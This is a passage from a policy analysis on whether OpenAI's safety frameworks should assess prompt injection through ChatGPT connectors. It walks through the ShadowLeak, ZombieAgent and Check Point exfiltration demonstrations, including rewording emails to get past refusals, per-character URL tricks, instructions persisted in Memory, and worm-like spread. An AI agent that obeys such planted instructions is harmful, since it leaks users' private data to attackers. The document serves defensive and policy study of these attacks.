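OpenAI has moved its boundary between safety and security. In late 2025, its security bounty excluded problems with model behaviour, on the grounds that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", unless the behaviour had a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose real risks even if they don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The first item on its list is third-party prompt injection that makes an agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The new bounty still excludes jailbreaks.

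SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* confirms that the programme accepts reports about connectors. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams both triage submissions and can move them between their programmes. A report about a hostile email could therefore end up with either team, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't sharply separate safety problems from security problems.

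To qualify for a reward from OpenAI, an injection must work at least half the time. The email attack mentioned earlier, with its 50% success rate, would only just qualify. A minimum rate helps staff reproduce the problem, but it doesn't measure the danger well. If a thousand assistants read an email that works one time in ten, the attacker can expect about a hundred successes. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

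The safety programme pays up to $7,500 and, according to SecurityWeek, requires researchers' reports to include clear recommendations for reducing the risk. The security programme can pay considerably more for the most serious flaws. The technology news site DIGIT gives its maximum as $100,000, while the programme's Bugcrowd page listed $20,000 in late 2025.

Prompt injection may also fall under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, outlined in its Frontier Governance Framework. Staff can start the process after an automated alert, a user's complaint, a press report or a warning from a regulator. They assess the severity, contain the problem, look for its cause and check whether the law requires a report to the authorities. OpenAI describes the plan as broad, so it could plausibly cover a large leak through hijacked assistants. But the framework doesn't define an AI safety incident,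 and OpenAI's separate plan for cybersecurity incidents might cover the same leak. The framework contains no general promise to tell the public about incidents under either plan.

System cards can also include results from agent hijacking tests, as xAI's model cards have, but a bad result doesn't delay a release unless the developer has committed to act on it.

The table sets out what each of OpenAI's measures can do about a connector.

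| Measure | Who decides | What the public learns | Can it delay a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bug bounty | OpenAI's security team | Details after a fix, if someone publishes them | No, it deals with flaws in existing products |
| Safety bug bounty | OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams | The same | No, for the same reason |
| CVE number | OpenAI first, then the CVE Program if someone objects | A public record of the flaw | No |
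| Elevated Risk label | OpenAI | That a feature carries additional risk | No, people can use the feature with the label |
| Lockdown Mode | The user or administrator | Which features it limits | No, but it keeps some features from people who turn it on |
| AI safety incident plan | OpenAI's response teams | Possibly nothing | No, it begins with a suspected incident |
| System card | OpenAI | Test results and safeguards | Not by itself |
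| Frontier safety frameworks | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Results for major launches | Yes, but only for the severe risks they cover |

OpenAI has made a public commitment for the risks in its frameworks. Under the governance framework, for example, it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds measures that reduce that risk enough. None of the other measures in the table includes a comparable commitment for a connector that leaks private data, though OpenAI's security staff may well hold back an unsafe connector in practice.

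### How many agents have their own safety documents?

Few agents come with published safety evidence of their own. For their index, Staufer and colleagues searched public documents about 30 agents up to the end of 2025 and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. They looked for information about each agent as a whole, because tests of a model alone can miss problems that arise from the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

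They found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper they count two, so the exact figure is uncertain. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They found documented defences against prompt injection for seven.

Eighteen of the agents had a bug bounty or similar programme for reporting flaws, more than three times as many as had published internal safety results. So for most of these products, outsiders could report a flaw after launch but couldn't read what the developer had found before launch.

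These figures describe what developers publish, which may be less than what they do. A company can test an agent thoroughly and keep the results private, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The survey is also almost a year old, and developers have released many agents since. Its count of system cards may still overstate the coverage of connectors, because an agent's card describes the agent at release. If the developer adds a mailbox connector six months later, the card won't cover it unless someone updates the card.

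## How much harm have connector exploits done, and how much could they do?

Outside researchers have taken data from ChatGPT through its Gmail connector in at least three separate demonstrations since mid-2025. As of December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that criminals have done the same to a real user. The harm on record is therefore small, but the possible harm is much larger. It depends on how many people an attack reaches and how much each person loses.

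### Three demonstrations against ChatGPT

Radware reported the earliest of the three, ShadowLeak, to OpenAI in June 2025. It worked against Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. The attack required a user who had given Deep Research access to both Gmail and the web, and the attacker only had to send that user an email. When the user later asked for research on the day's messages, the agent also read the attacker's email. It then found an employee's name and home address in another message and sent them to a web server the attacker controlled, without the user clicking on anything or seeing anything unusual.

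This took the researchers several attempts. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the agent rejected their first, direct requests for personal data as malicious. The researchers then reworded the email, studied which tools the agent had, and found ways around further restrictions until the attack worked every time they repeated it, though they don't say how many times that was. This was an adaptive attack, and a tester who had stopped after the first two drafts would have concluded that the agent was safe.

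The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its staff's computers and network couldn't have seen the leak. EchoLeak, an earlier attack that Aim Security demonstrated on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, instead leaked data when the user's device loaded content the attacker had supplied.

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August, about seven weeks after Radware reported it, but didn't acknowledge the flaw to Radware until 3 September. Radware published its advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), on 18 September. The advisory lists health records, legal strategy and passwords among the data at risk, but these are examples of what a mailbox might contain, and the demonstration took only a name and an address.

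Within two months, Radware had a new attack, ZombieAgent (the Radware flaw described earlier). After ShadowLeak, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it found in outside text, so that it couldn't attach stolen data to a link. The researchers got around this by supplying a set of finished addresses, each standing for a single character. ChatGPT could then spell out the data by opening them in sequence, without changing any of them.

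ZombieAgent could also outlast a single conversation. In one version, the user gave ChatGPT a file containing hidden instructions, which ChatGPT saved in Memory, the feature that stores information about a user between chats. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered each message, even in a new chat. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking Memory in any chat that had already used a connector, but the researchers found that ChatGPT could still use Memory first and then a connector.

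Bugcrowd, OpenAI's bounty platform, reproduced the attack four days after Radware reported it, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days after the report, according to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*. OpenAI moved connectors from beta to general availability in December 2025, the month of the fix, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Bugcrowd therefore knew of a confirmed and reliable attack for most of the last three months of the beta. A rule requiring an assessment before general release would have applied at about this point.

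The third case combined a planted instruction with a more ordinary engineering mistake. Researchers at the security company Check Point found it in June 2026 and published it on 8 September, according to CNews' Russian report *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT runs code for its users in containers, isolated environments that can't reach the internet or one another. But the containers could all reach one internal server that supplied software packages and write notes on the items stored there, so a container working for one account could leave a message for a container working for another.

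To use this channel, an attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured) with the instruction hidden in its settings. Pasting in a stranger's prompt is closer to falling for a scam than to indirect prompt injection, but the other two routes fit the definition reasonably well. Once the instruction was in place, the victim only had to send one ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, and in the background it collected the attacker's task, read the victim's Gmail and left the results where the attacker's account could pick them up.

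The victim's one clue was a small "Talked to Gmail" label that appeared with the answer, after ChatGPT had already read the mail, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). The channel had closed by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the server.

| Case | What the attacker needed | What the researchers took | Time to a fix | Confirmed victims |
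|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak (2025) | An email to someone who used Deep Research with Gmail and the web | An employee's name and address | About seven weeks from the report | None known |
| ZombieAgent (2025) | An email to someone with a connected mailbox, or a file that the user gave to ChatGPT | Personal data from Gmail and, in one version, from later chats | 81 days from the report | None known |
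| Check Point's cross-account flaw (2026) | An instruction in the victim's session and a connected app | Email data from Gmail | Just over three months at most from the discovery | None known |

Radware and Check Point sell security products, and Radware's reports advertise one for AI agents, so both companies benefit if the danger seems large. Their main findings still look sound, because Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent and OpenAI acknowledged the other two flaws. Radware also argues that the same attacks would work through Outlook, Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and any other connector that feeds text to ChatGPT. This is plausible given how connectors work, but less certain because Radware mainly used Gmail in its demonstrations.

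### Each fix closed one way out

In all three cases, OpenAI stopped the attack by closing the route the data left through. That breaks Willison's trifecta, but ChatGPT has many such routes, and researchers keep finding more.

Two other flaws from 2026 show this, although both exposed the contents of chats rather than connected accounts. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden path from ChatGPT's supposedly isolated code environment to the public internet, through which a single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files. In November, researchers disclosed that crafted content could extract chat data through ChatGPT's HTML preview, even with Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI had patched that flaw by the time The Hacker News published *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*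 (2026).

The November flaw matters most here because it shows that even Lockdown Mode protects users only if OpenAI has found every exit.

People who favour the present arrangement can fairly say that it worked. Researchers found the flaws, told OpenAI privately, and published after the fix, with no known victims in the meantime. Nobody can tell from the record whether anyone else found the same flaws first. An attacker needed no special equipment to use ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent, only an email and some patience, and OpenAI took weeks or months to fix each.

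### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers are certainly trying prompt injection on real targets. The published evidence comes mostly from web pages, which anyone can inspect, and it includes more attempts than successful thefts.

In the largest search, Google researchers scanned Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, for known patterns of injected text. Many of the first matches were harmless examples quoted in articles and papers about prompt injection, which the researchers removed using Google's Gemini model and human reviewers, as SecurityWeek reports. The remaining injections included pranks, attempts to promote a site in AI summaries, requests that AI systems stay away, and a smaller number of attempts to steal data or delete files.

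Malicious prompt injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Without the underlying count, we can't tell whether that means a handful of extra pages or thousands. Google also found few advanced attacks, such as the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers weren't yet using that research at scale. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the passage.

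The security company Forcepoint published a similar study in the same week in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes the ten injections it found on live pages. One contained a command for coding assistants to delete files, another a request for secret access keys, and a third full directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Several sites had the same templates, which suggested to Forcepoint that some attackers were using the same tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

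In July 2026, another security company, Zscaler, came closer to finding victims. It discovered a site that posed as the official website of a software library and told visiting agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave a test agent a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 language models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two of Google's Gemini models. The attacker's digital wallet had received some real payments, but none for the amount the site requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Those payments may therefore have been unrelated to the site.

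None of this shows that connector attacks are rare. Google left out social media and had no access to private email, so it couldn't have found a message like the one in ShadowLeak. Victims are also unlikely to report an attack they can't see. OpenAI can see much more than outsiders because the data in these attacks passes through its systems. The lack of confirmed victims is some evidence against large, clumsy campaigns, since people would probably have noticed missing money or a flood of identical emails. It is much weaker evidence against a few careful thefts from chosen targets.

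### Could an injection spread by itself?

An attack would do far more damage if each hijacked agent passed it on to others. Researchers have tried to build attacks that spread this way between AI assistants, like computer worms, which copy themselves from one machine to the next.

The best-known experiment is Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built in 2024 and named after a 1988 internet worm. They wrote an email with hidden instructions that told an assistant to copy them into its replies. The assistant searched a store of old mail when drafting new messages, so it could retrieve the hostile text and include it in a reply to someone else. The recipient's assistant then stored that reply and could repeat the cycle. The researchers used Morris II to steal personal data and send spam. But they tested it in a laboratory on their own assistants, which ran on models that are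 now long out of date. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but we can infer little from it about how far the attack would get in a current commercial product.

ZombieAgent spread in a simpler way. The hijacked assistant collected email addresses from the inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which mailed the same hostile message to each address. In its press release, Radware (2026) warned of a "worm-like" campaign inside organisations. That term slightly overstates the attack, because the attacker's server sends the infected messages rather than ChatGPT, so blocking that server would stop the spread. Radware does not report how many mailboxes the attack reached or how many rounds it completed.

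Whether such an attack grows or dies out depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent leads to. That number can be written as

$$R = n \times d \times c \times r \times s$$

Here *n* is the number of addresses taken from each mailbox, *d* is the share of messages that get past spam filters, and *c* is the share of recipients who have connected a vulnerable assistant to their mail. *r* is the share of those assistants that read the message before someone stops the attack, and *s* is the attack success rate. The attack grows if *R* is above 1 and fades if *R* is below 1.

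Nobody has published these values for a real product, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose each mailbox yields 100 addresses, half the messages arrive, half the relevant assistants read them in time, and half the attacks work. If 5% of recipients have connected a vulnerable assistant, *R* is about 0.6, and an attack that starts in one mailbox reaches fewer than three mailboxes on average before it dies out. If the attack starts in a company where half the staff have connected a vulnerable assistant, *R* is about 6. The third round alone would then hijack more than 200 agents, provided enough colleagues hadn't already received the message.

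Large organisations that give every employee the same assistant are therefore the most likely place for an outbreak. Several things would slow it even there:

- **Mail filters.** Hundreds of nearly identical messages from an unfamiliar server are the kind of pattern that email providers already look for.
- **Waiting for the user.** In the ZombieAgent demonstration, nothing happened until the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. Tasks that start whenever a new email arrives would remove this delay.
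- **Differences between models.** Only four of the 26 models in Zscaler's test paid the fee, so an attack written for one assistant may fail on another. This is less help when hundreds of millions of people use the same one.
- **Central control.** OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, whereas the owners of ordinary computers have to install updates one by one.

OpenAI would presumably respond faster to a visible outbreak than it did to a private report of ZombieAgent. But an attack that spreads slowly and only copies data might go unnoticed for some time.

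### How large could the losses be?

Useful comparisons are the $1 billion in OpenAI's governance framework and the "hundreds of billions" of dollars in its Preparedness Framework. For the second, this calculation uses $200 billion, the lowest natural reading of that phrase.

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of hijacked accounts by the average loss from each. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI. There is no good figure for the average loss because there are no confirmed victims. The closest substitutes are the amounts that attackers have asked agents to pay, which were $1 to $5 on the sites that Zscaler found and $5,000 on one that Forcepoint found. These are demands rather than losses, but they give a rough idea of how much criminals hope to take. The table adds three round numbers between them.

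| Average loss per account | Accounts needed for $1 billion | Accounts needed for $200 billion | Loss if every weekly user were a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 200 million | 40 billion | $6 billion |
| $10 | 100 million | 20 billion | $12 billion |
| $100 | 10 million | 2 billion | $120 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 200 million | $1.2 trillion |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 40 million | $6 trillion |

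If each victim lost $100, it would take 10 million victims, less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, to reach $1 billion in losses. Even if every user lost $100, the total would be $120 billion, short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions. At $10 each, the total would be far below the threshold. At $1,000 each, losses would reach $200 billion with 200 million victims, or one user in six.

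An attack on every user is not realistic, because many people haven't connected anything and some attacks fail. Suppose instead that a tenth of weekly users have connected a mailbox, that an attacker reaches a tenth of those before OpenAI closes the flaw, and that half of the attacks work. All three shares are guesses. They give 6 million hijacked accounts, with the following losses:

- $60 million at $10 per account;
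- $600 million at $100;
- $6 billion at $1,000.

Losses would reach $200 billion only if each of the 6 million accounts lost about $33,000. On these assumptions, one successful campaign against consumers could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in losses, but this would fall far short of severe harm.

Even the middle figures may be too high, because a thief with access to 6 million mailboxes still has to find the valuable messages, get past each bank's checks and move the funds before someone notices. Zscaler's director of security research suspects that attackers keep their demands small to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. Those spending limits also cap what each victim can lose directly.

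### Losses that an average hides

The calculation wrongly treats all accounts as roughly equal. An agent that works for a company's finance director may be able to read contracts, payroll files and merger plans, and may find passwords that open other systems. If each organisation loses $10 million on average (another invented figure), total losses reach $1 billion after 100 organisations and $200 billion after 20,000. Reaching $200 billion at $1,000 per consumer would take 200 million consumers. The attacker also has more reason to prepare each attack on an organisation carefully. A severity estimate based on consumer accounts therefore probably understates the danger from agents with wide access inside businesses and governments.

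Some of the worst harm to individuals involves no financial loss, so it does not show up in dollar totals. In its ShadowLeak demonstration, Radware obtained a person's name and home address, which a stalker would want. A violent former partner already knows the victim's email address, may know which services they use, and can guess which messages will look ordinary. An attacker could also use private letters, medical results and photographs for blackmail.

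An attacker can also change information instead of stealing it. In one version of ZombieAgent, the researchers altered the medical history stored in ChatGPT's Memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm also includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. With 6 million hijacked accounts, 2,000 grave injuries would mean one for every 3,000 accounts. There is no evidence that any attack has injured anyone, and most people would check serious medical advice with a doctor. But a campaign of that size could reach the threshold with a low rate of injury, whereas reaching it through financial harm would require an enormous average loss per account.

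## Do the frameworks' own criteria justify leaving prompt injection out?

OpenAI has published the conditions that a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category, one of the areas in which it tests models before release. It appears never to have publicly applied them to prompt injection, but they are precise enough for outsiders to try. Injection through connectors probably fails, mainly on severity, though it comes closer to qualifying than its absence from the framework might suggest. A risk must meet every condition to be included.

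People can also defend leaving prompt injection out with broader arguments: that frameworks measure capabilities, that a narrow scope keeps attention on the worst risks, and that security teams already know how to handle such flaws. These arguments vary in strength, and none shows that a connector can safely launch without an assessment.

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets five conditions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of Forum members' practices, lists four similar features that make a risk suitable for a framework.

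| OpenAI's condition | What OpenAI requires | The Forum's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm | A credible path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm | None |
| Severe | A plausible way for the harm to reach OpenAI's threshold | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
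| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale, with that type of attacker or at that cost using the tools of 2021 | More than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Harm that may come too fast for developers to react, or that may be permanent |

### How does connector injection fare?

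Researchers have used prompt injection to take data through ChatGPT's Gmail connector at least three times, so the mechanism is hard to dispute. Few threats in the frameworks have such direct evidence. Developers have no long record of past disasters, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, so they rely on limited evidence when they judge how a harm might come about.

A sceptic can reply that OpenAI requires a path to *severe* harm, and that nobody has shown how a leak from one mailbox would lead to a national disaster. The path must also depend on frontier AI, whereas prompt injection works on old or weak models too. Two of the four models that paid the fake fee in Zscaler's test were versions of Llama 3, released in 2024. Prompt injection is therefore a plausible way to cause harm, but it is much less certain that the harm would be catastrophic.

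Connector injection only partly meets the measurability criterion. Testers can record how often an attack succeeds, and the result is usually clear, since the private data either reached the attacker's server or didn't. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a success rate doesn't capture what an agent can reach or how an attacker might adapt.

Severity is the hardest condition to meet. Under the earlier guesses, a campaign that hijacked 6 million consumer accounts would have to cost each victim about $33,000 to reach $200 billion. The strongest argument for severity therefore relies on agents inside large organisations or on physical injuries, and no incident so far supports it.

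The result also depends on whose threshold one uses. The Forum sets the threshold for catastrophic economic damage at tens of billions of dollars, about a tenth of OpenAI's threshold. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes tens of billions of pounds in damage or more than 1,000 deaths. To reach $20 billion, the same campaign would need to steal an average of about $3,300 from each of 6 million people, which is still a lot but no longer absurd.

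OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so on a literal reading, years of small thefts through prompt injection could add up to the threshold. But ordinary email fraud might then qualify too, which OpenAI surely doesn't intend.

Whether the harm is "net new" depends on how one describes it. If the harm is that a stranger can read someone's private mail, it isn't new, because criminals could do that in 2021 by guessing passwords, sending phishing messages or breaking into mail servers. But OpenAI also asks whether the same attacker could have achieved the outcome at the same scale and cost. Attacks like ShadowLeak, which steal data by instructing the victim's own software to send it, weren't practical in 2021, because few people had software that would follow an attacker's written instructions.

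OpenAI's wording is hard to apply to prompt injection. It refers to what people could do "without access to frontier AI", which suggests an attacker who uses a model, but in prompt injection the victim supplies the model. The Forum's version is easier to apply because it only requires the new method to be more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. Testing that would require comparing the cost and success of hostile emails aimed at assistants with those of phishing emails aimed at people. Without that comparison, both sides have a reasonable case.

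Whether the last condition is met depends on whether it is applied to the flaw or to the leaked data. OpenAI can repair a flaw for every user at once, and it can switch a connector off. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed review of the 2025 version on an online forum, considers misuse of hosted models relatively low-stakes, partly because the developer can withdraw the model and partly because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. The first reason also applies to connectors, but the second applies less because a ShadowLeak victim would have seen nothing unusual.

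However, nobody can recall leaked data such as a home address, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. The text of OpenAI's condition favours counting such a leak as irremediable, because it is about whether anyone can remedy the *harm* once it happens, not whether engineers can fix the cause. By that reading, theft of private information meets the condition and theft of money often doesn't. The harm must still be severe, though, so the earlier problem remains.

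### How strictly does OpenAI apply the test?

OpenAI uses more judgement than the list of conditions suggests. When it made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category, it described the risk as plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", the acceleration as "hard-to-track" and the consequences as "hard-to-predict". It gave no estimate of deaths or damage. The decision may well be right, since losing control of AI development could be far worse than any number of leaked mailboxes. But the decision shows that OpenAI can track a risk without first calculating that the harm would reach its threshold.

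OpenAI made nuclear weapons a Research Category even though the possible harm is enormous. It explained that outsiders can't fully study the subject without classified information, and that building the weapons takes scarce materials and a great deal of expertise.

Prompt injection might also fit better in the Research Categories, which include capabilities that only contribute to severe harm, than in the Tracked Categories. A hijacked agent could contribute to a disaster that it couldn't cause alone. OpenAI would still need to describe prompt injection as a capability.

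### Is injection a capability at all?

Tests under the frameworks mainly measure capabilities, which are things a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. Prompt injection is a failure of robustness, which is how reliably a model behaves as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave.

This difference affects how a threshold works. The Forum considers the if-then structure of frameworks, in which a dangerous ability triggers stronger safeguards, especially useful for risks that haven't materialised yet, but prompt injection already has. If OpenAI set a threshold at "an outsider can sometimes hijack this agent", every current agent would probably cross it, so the threshold wouldn't help OpenAI identify which launch to worry about. A more capable model may also be harder to hijack, in which case the danger wouldn't rise steadily with capability.

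These are good reasons not to treat injection like biology or cybersecurity, but they don't show that robustness is outside a framework's scope, because OpenAI already measures it under its own framework. If a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI can argue that release is safe because the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks. Its evidence might include how much effort testers need to get past the refusals, the results of jailbreak bounties, and the time it takes to fix a known jailbreak. Tests of connectors could produce similar kinds of evidence.

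OpenAI examines robustness mainly after it has found a dangerous capability. That order makes sense for a chatbot that only produces text, because a person can't trick it into revealing useful information about pathogens if it has none. But when an agent is connected to a mailbox, even an ordinary ability such as forwarding a message becomes harmful if an attacker controls the agent. Access determines how much harm a failure could do, much as capability does for a model that could help build a weapon.

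A rule for connectors could keep the if-then structure and use access as the trigger. If an agent would meet all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta, the developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. This would distinguish between launches even though every model has some weakness. It would also fit OpenAI's newer practice of considering access as well as capabilities.

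The capability argument may also hide a gap in how OpenAI accounts for the causes of harm. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticises OpenAI for dividing threats into malicious users and misaligned models, which leaves out mistakes and dangers that arise between several agents. More broadly, he thinks it is hopeless to defend only against threats that one can describe in detail beforehand. He has advanced AI in mind rather than stolen email, but prompt injection also falls into the gap he describes.

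### Does a narrow scope protect attention?

OpenAI sets a high threshold so that risks get attention in proportion to their size, which is a common reason. Google DeepMind (2025) designed its framework on the same principle. The Forum adds that nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate manageable risks from those that require exceptional precautions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must review the test results for every deployment that the framework covers, and OpenAI wrote the 2025 version partly because it was releasing models more often. If the group also had to review every new link to a calendar or a to-do list, its members would have less time to question a biology result. They might also read the next report less carefully after approving a hundred harmless connectors in a row.

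But proportion only supports a lighter check on smaller risks, not the absence of one. The Forum itself recommends tiers, with general risk management for ordinary risks and special handling for possible catastrophes. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a further kind of threshold, called Tracked Capability Levels, to parts of its framework, which shows that developers can add tiers as their needs change.

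Some frameworks also cover harms far less severe than a pandemic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority address risks such as large-scale unlawful discrimination or child sexual exploitation. These developers evidently think a framework can cover more than weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI without losing its focus.

The testing also draws on different people, since security engineers would test a mailbox connector and biologists test a model's knowledge of pathogens. Leaders' time is shared, though, so the attention argument is a strong reason to keep routine connectors away from the Safety Advisory Group, but it only weakly supports leaving them unassessed.

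### Do security teams already have the right methods?

Security engineers have dealt with hostile input for decades, and many of their methods apply to agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that developers have more established tools when a safety principle for agents comes from security engineering. It also finds many open problems, especially when agents interact with each other or depend on components from outside suppliers.

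The Forum says frameworks exist because conventional risk management may not be adequate for some risks. If it is adequate for prompt injection, leaving prompt injection out of the frameworks is sensible. So far, conventional risk management has worked well for individual flaws, such as the routes that OpenAI closed after each demonstration, but less well for the underlying weakness, which no patch removes.

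*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of how developers build and test agents, notes that attackers can adapt their instructions to get past defences that rely on wording in the prompt. The survey therefore calls security "a systems problem" and recommends several layers of protection, such as restricted tools, user confirmation for sensitive actions and a separate component that checks the agent's plan.

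Most of these are design decisions, which are much easier to make before a launch. If a million people already rely on an assistant to send mail without asking, the developer will find it hard to add a confirmation step. Good security practice therefore supports early assessment. OpenAI's security controls for High models include penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, and reviews of its more sensitive components before deployment. OpenAI's security team may already do much of what supporters of a pre-launch assessment want, though the company has not committed to publishing the results for each connector.

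### Should safety and security be separate?

Scholars disagree about how far to separate AI safety from AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues for a clear distinction, in which safety deals with unintentional failures and security with deliberate attacks. The two fields have different theoretical foundations and methods, so people who use the terms interchangeably may choose the wrong method for a problem. On this definition, prompt injection belongs to security, because an attacker writes the injected instructions on purpose.

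But the definition doesn't support the boundary in OpenAI's framework. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen also acts on purpose, as does a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid. The Forum notes that frontier frameworks focus more on intentional misuse than safety rules in other industries do. If developers moved every deliberate attack to their security teams, the frameworks would lose much of their content. Even *AI Safety vs. AI Security* acknowledges that misuse is difficult to classify.

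*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) distinguishes safety work, which tries to prevent the undesirable consequences of AI failures, from security work, which protects particular parts or properties of a system. Both can therefore apply to the same event. The paper uses AI that helps people sort email to show how a weakness in an AI component could spread into a wider cybersecurity problem. In the mailbox attack, security has failed because an outsider controls the assistant, and safety has failed because the user's bank letters end up with a stranger.

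The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) goes further and combines security and safety threats in a single list. It points out that an attacker may use prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal data at the same time. It defines security partly as protection from unauthorised use and safety partly as reliable behaviour, so a hijacked agent fails on both counts. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, has a commercial interest in this approach. Its comparison of frameworks gives full marks in every area only to its own, but the example doesn't depend on that comparison.

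Supporters of joining the fields can overstate their case too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists agentic systems among the deployments it covers, so *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) is wrong to claim that current frontier safety policies contain no references to agents. The paper's more modest claim, that rules written for harmful content don't fit software that takes actions, is easier to defend.

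Neither side's definitions settle when prompt injection should be assessed or whether the public should see the assessment. A company could call it a security problem and still require its security team to publish findings before launch, or call it a safety problem and publish nothing.

### What does the removal of persuasion show?

OpenAI has already removed one disputed risk, persuasion, from its framework. According to Mowshowitz, the Critical level in the first version, from 2023, described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and didn't keep it even as a Research Category.

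Besides saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, as a result of the change, OpenAI said it would stop assessing models for this risk before release.

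Several experts told Fortune that they disagreed. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states.

Mowshowitz tried to work out which of the five conditions persuasion had failed. The only technical explanation he could find was that its harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. He accepts the purpose of this condition, because the framework has less reason to cover a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he argues that persuasion might prevent its own remedy, since people who have been persuaded may not want it undone.

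An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the removal to Goldman and Kahn, saying that terms of use seemed a reasonable way to handle the risk. He considered persuasion vaguer than weapons or cyberattacks and difficult to test before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supported the removal, though with some concern about models that manipulate or deceive.

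Several other developers did the opposite in 2025, adding new sections to their frameworks that included harmful manipulation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI itself later included harmful manipulation in the governance framework it wrote for new laws. Companies with similar models and concerns can evidently make different choices about which risks their frameworks cover.

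The precedent of persuasion gives some support to leaving prompt injection out. Both can harm many people a little at a time, and neither has a clear route to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's other reason doesn't apply to prompt injection, because while society may have to work out how to live with persuasive machines, OpenAI decides which tools ChatGPT can use and when it must ask permission. The anonymous researcher's point about testing is also weaker here, because it is easier to check whether a stolen letter arrived than whether a conversation changed someone's vote.

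Mowshowitz's objection, however, has a close parallel in prompt injection. People can't repair a harm they don't know about, and a careful injection leaves the victim nothing to notice.

### What follows if injection fails the test?

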